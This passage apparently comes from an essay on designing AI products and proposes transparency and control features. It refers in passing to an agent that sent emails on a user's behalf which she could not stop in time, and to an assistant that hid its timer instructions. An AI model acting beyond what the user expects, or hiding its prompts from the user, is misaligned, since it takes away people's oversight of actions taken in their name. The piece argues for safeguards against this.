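A visible "Why did this appear?" link would suit features that start without being asked. The link under Meta AI's comment could have opened a sentence about the one-hour rule and a button that let the parent remove the reply. In Workout Buddy, the link could lead straight to the switch, which Selland spent several workouts looking for. An assistant that runs on a timer could show the timer's instruction in the chat instead of hiding it, as OpenClaw used to.

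Products with real autonomy need a different design change, because their users are more likely to underestimate what the products can do. A company could give the part that acts a different name and screen from the part that only chats, and make the user choose to switch between them. It could also have the agent save emails as drafts by default. If a user wants the agent to send emails, the product could hold each one for a few minutes and show a cancel button, which would have given Stanton a chance to stop hers.
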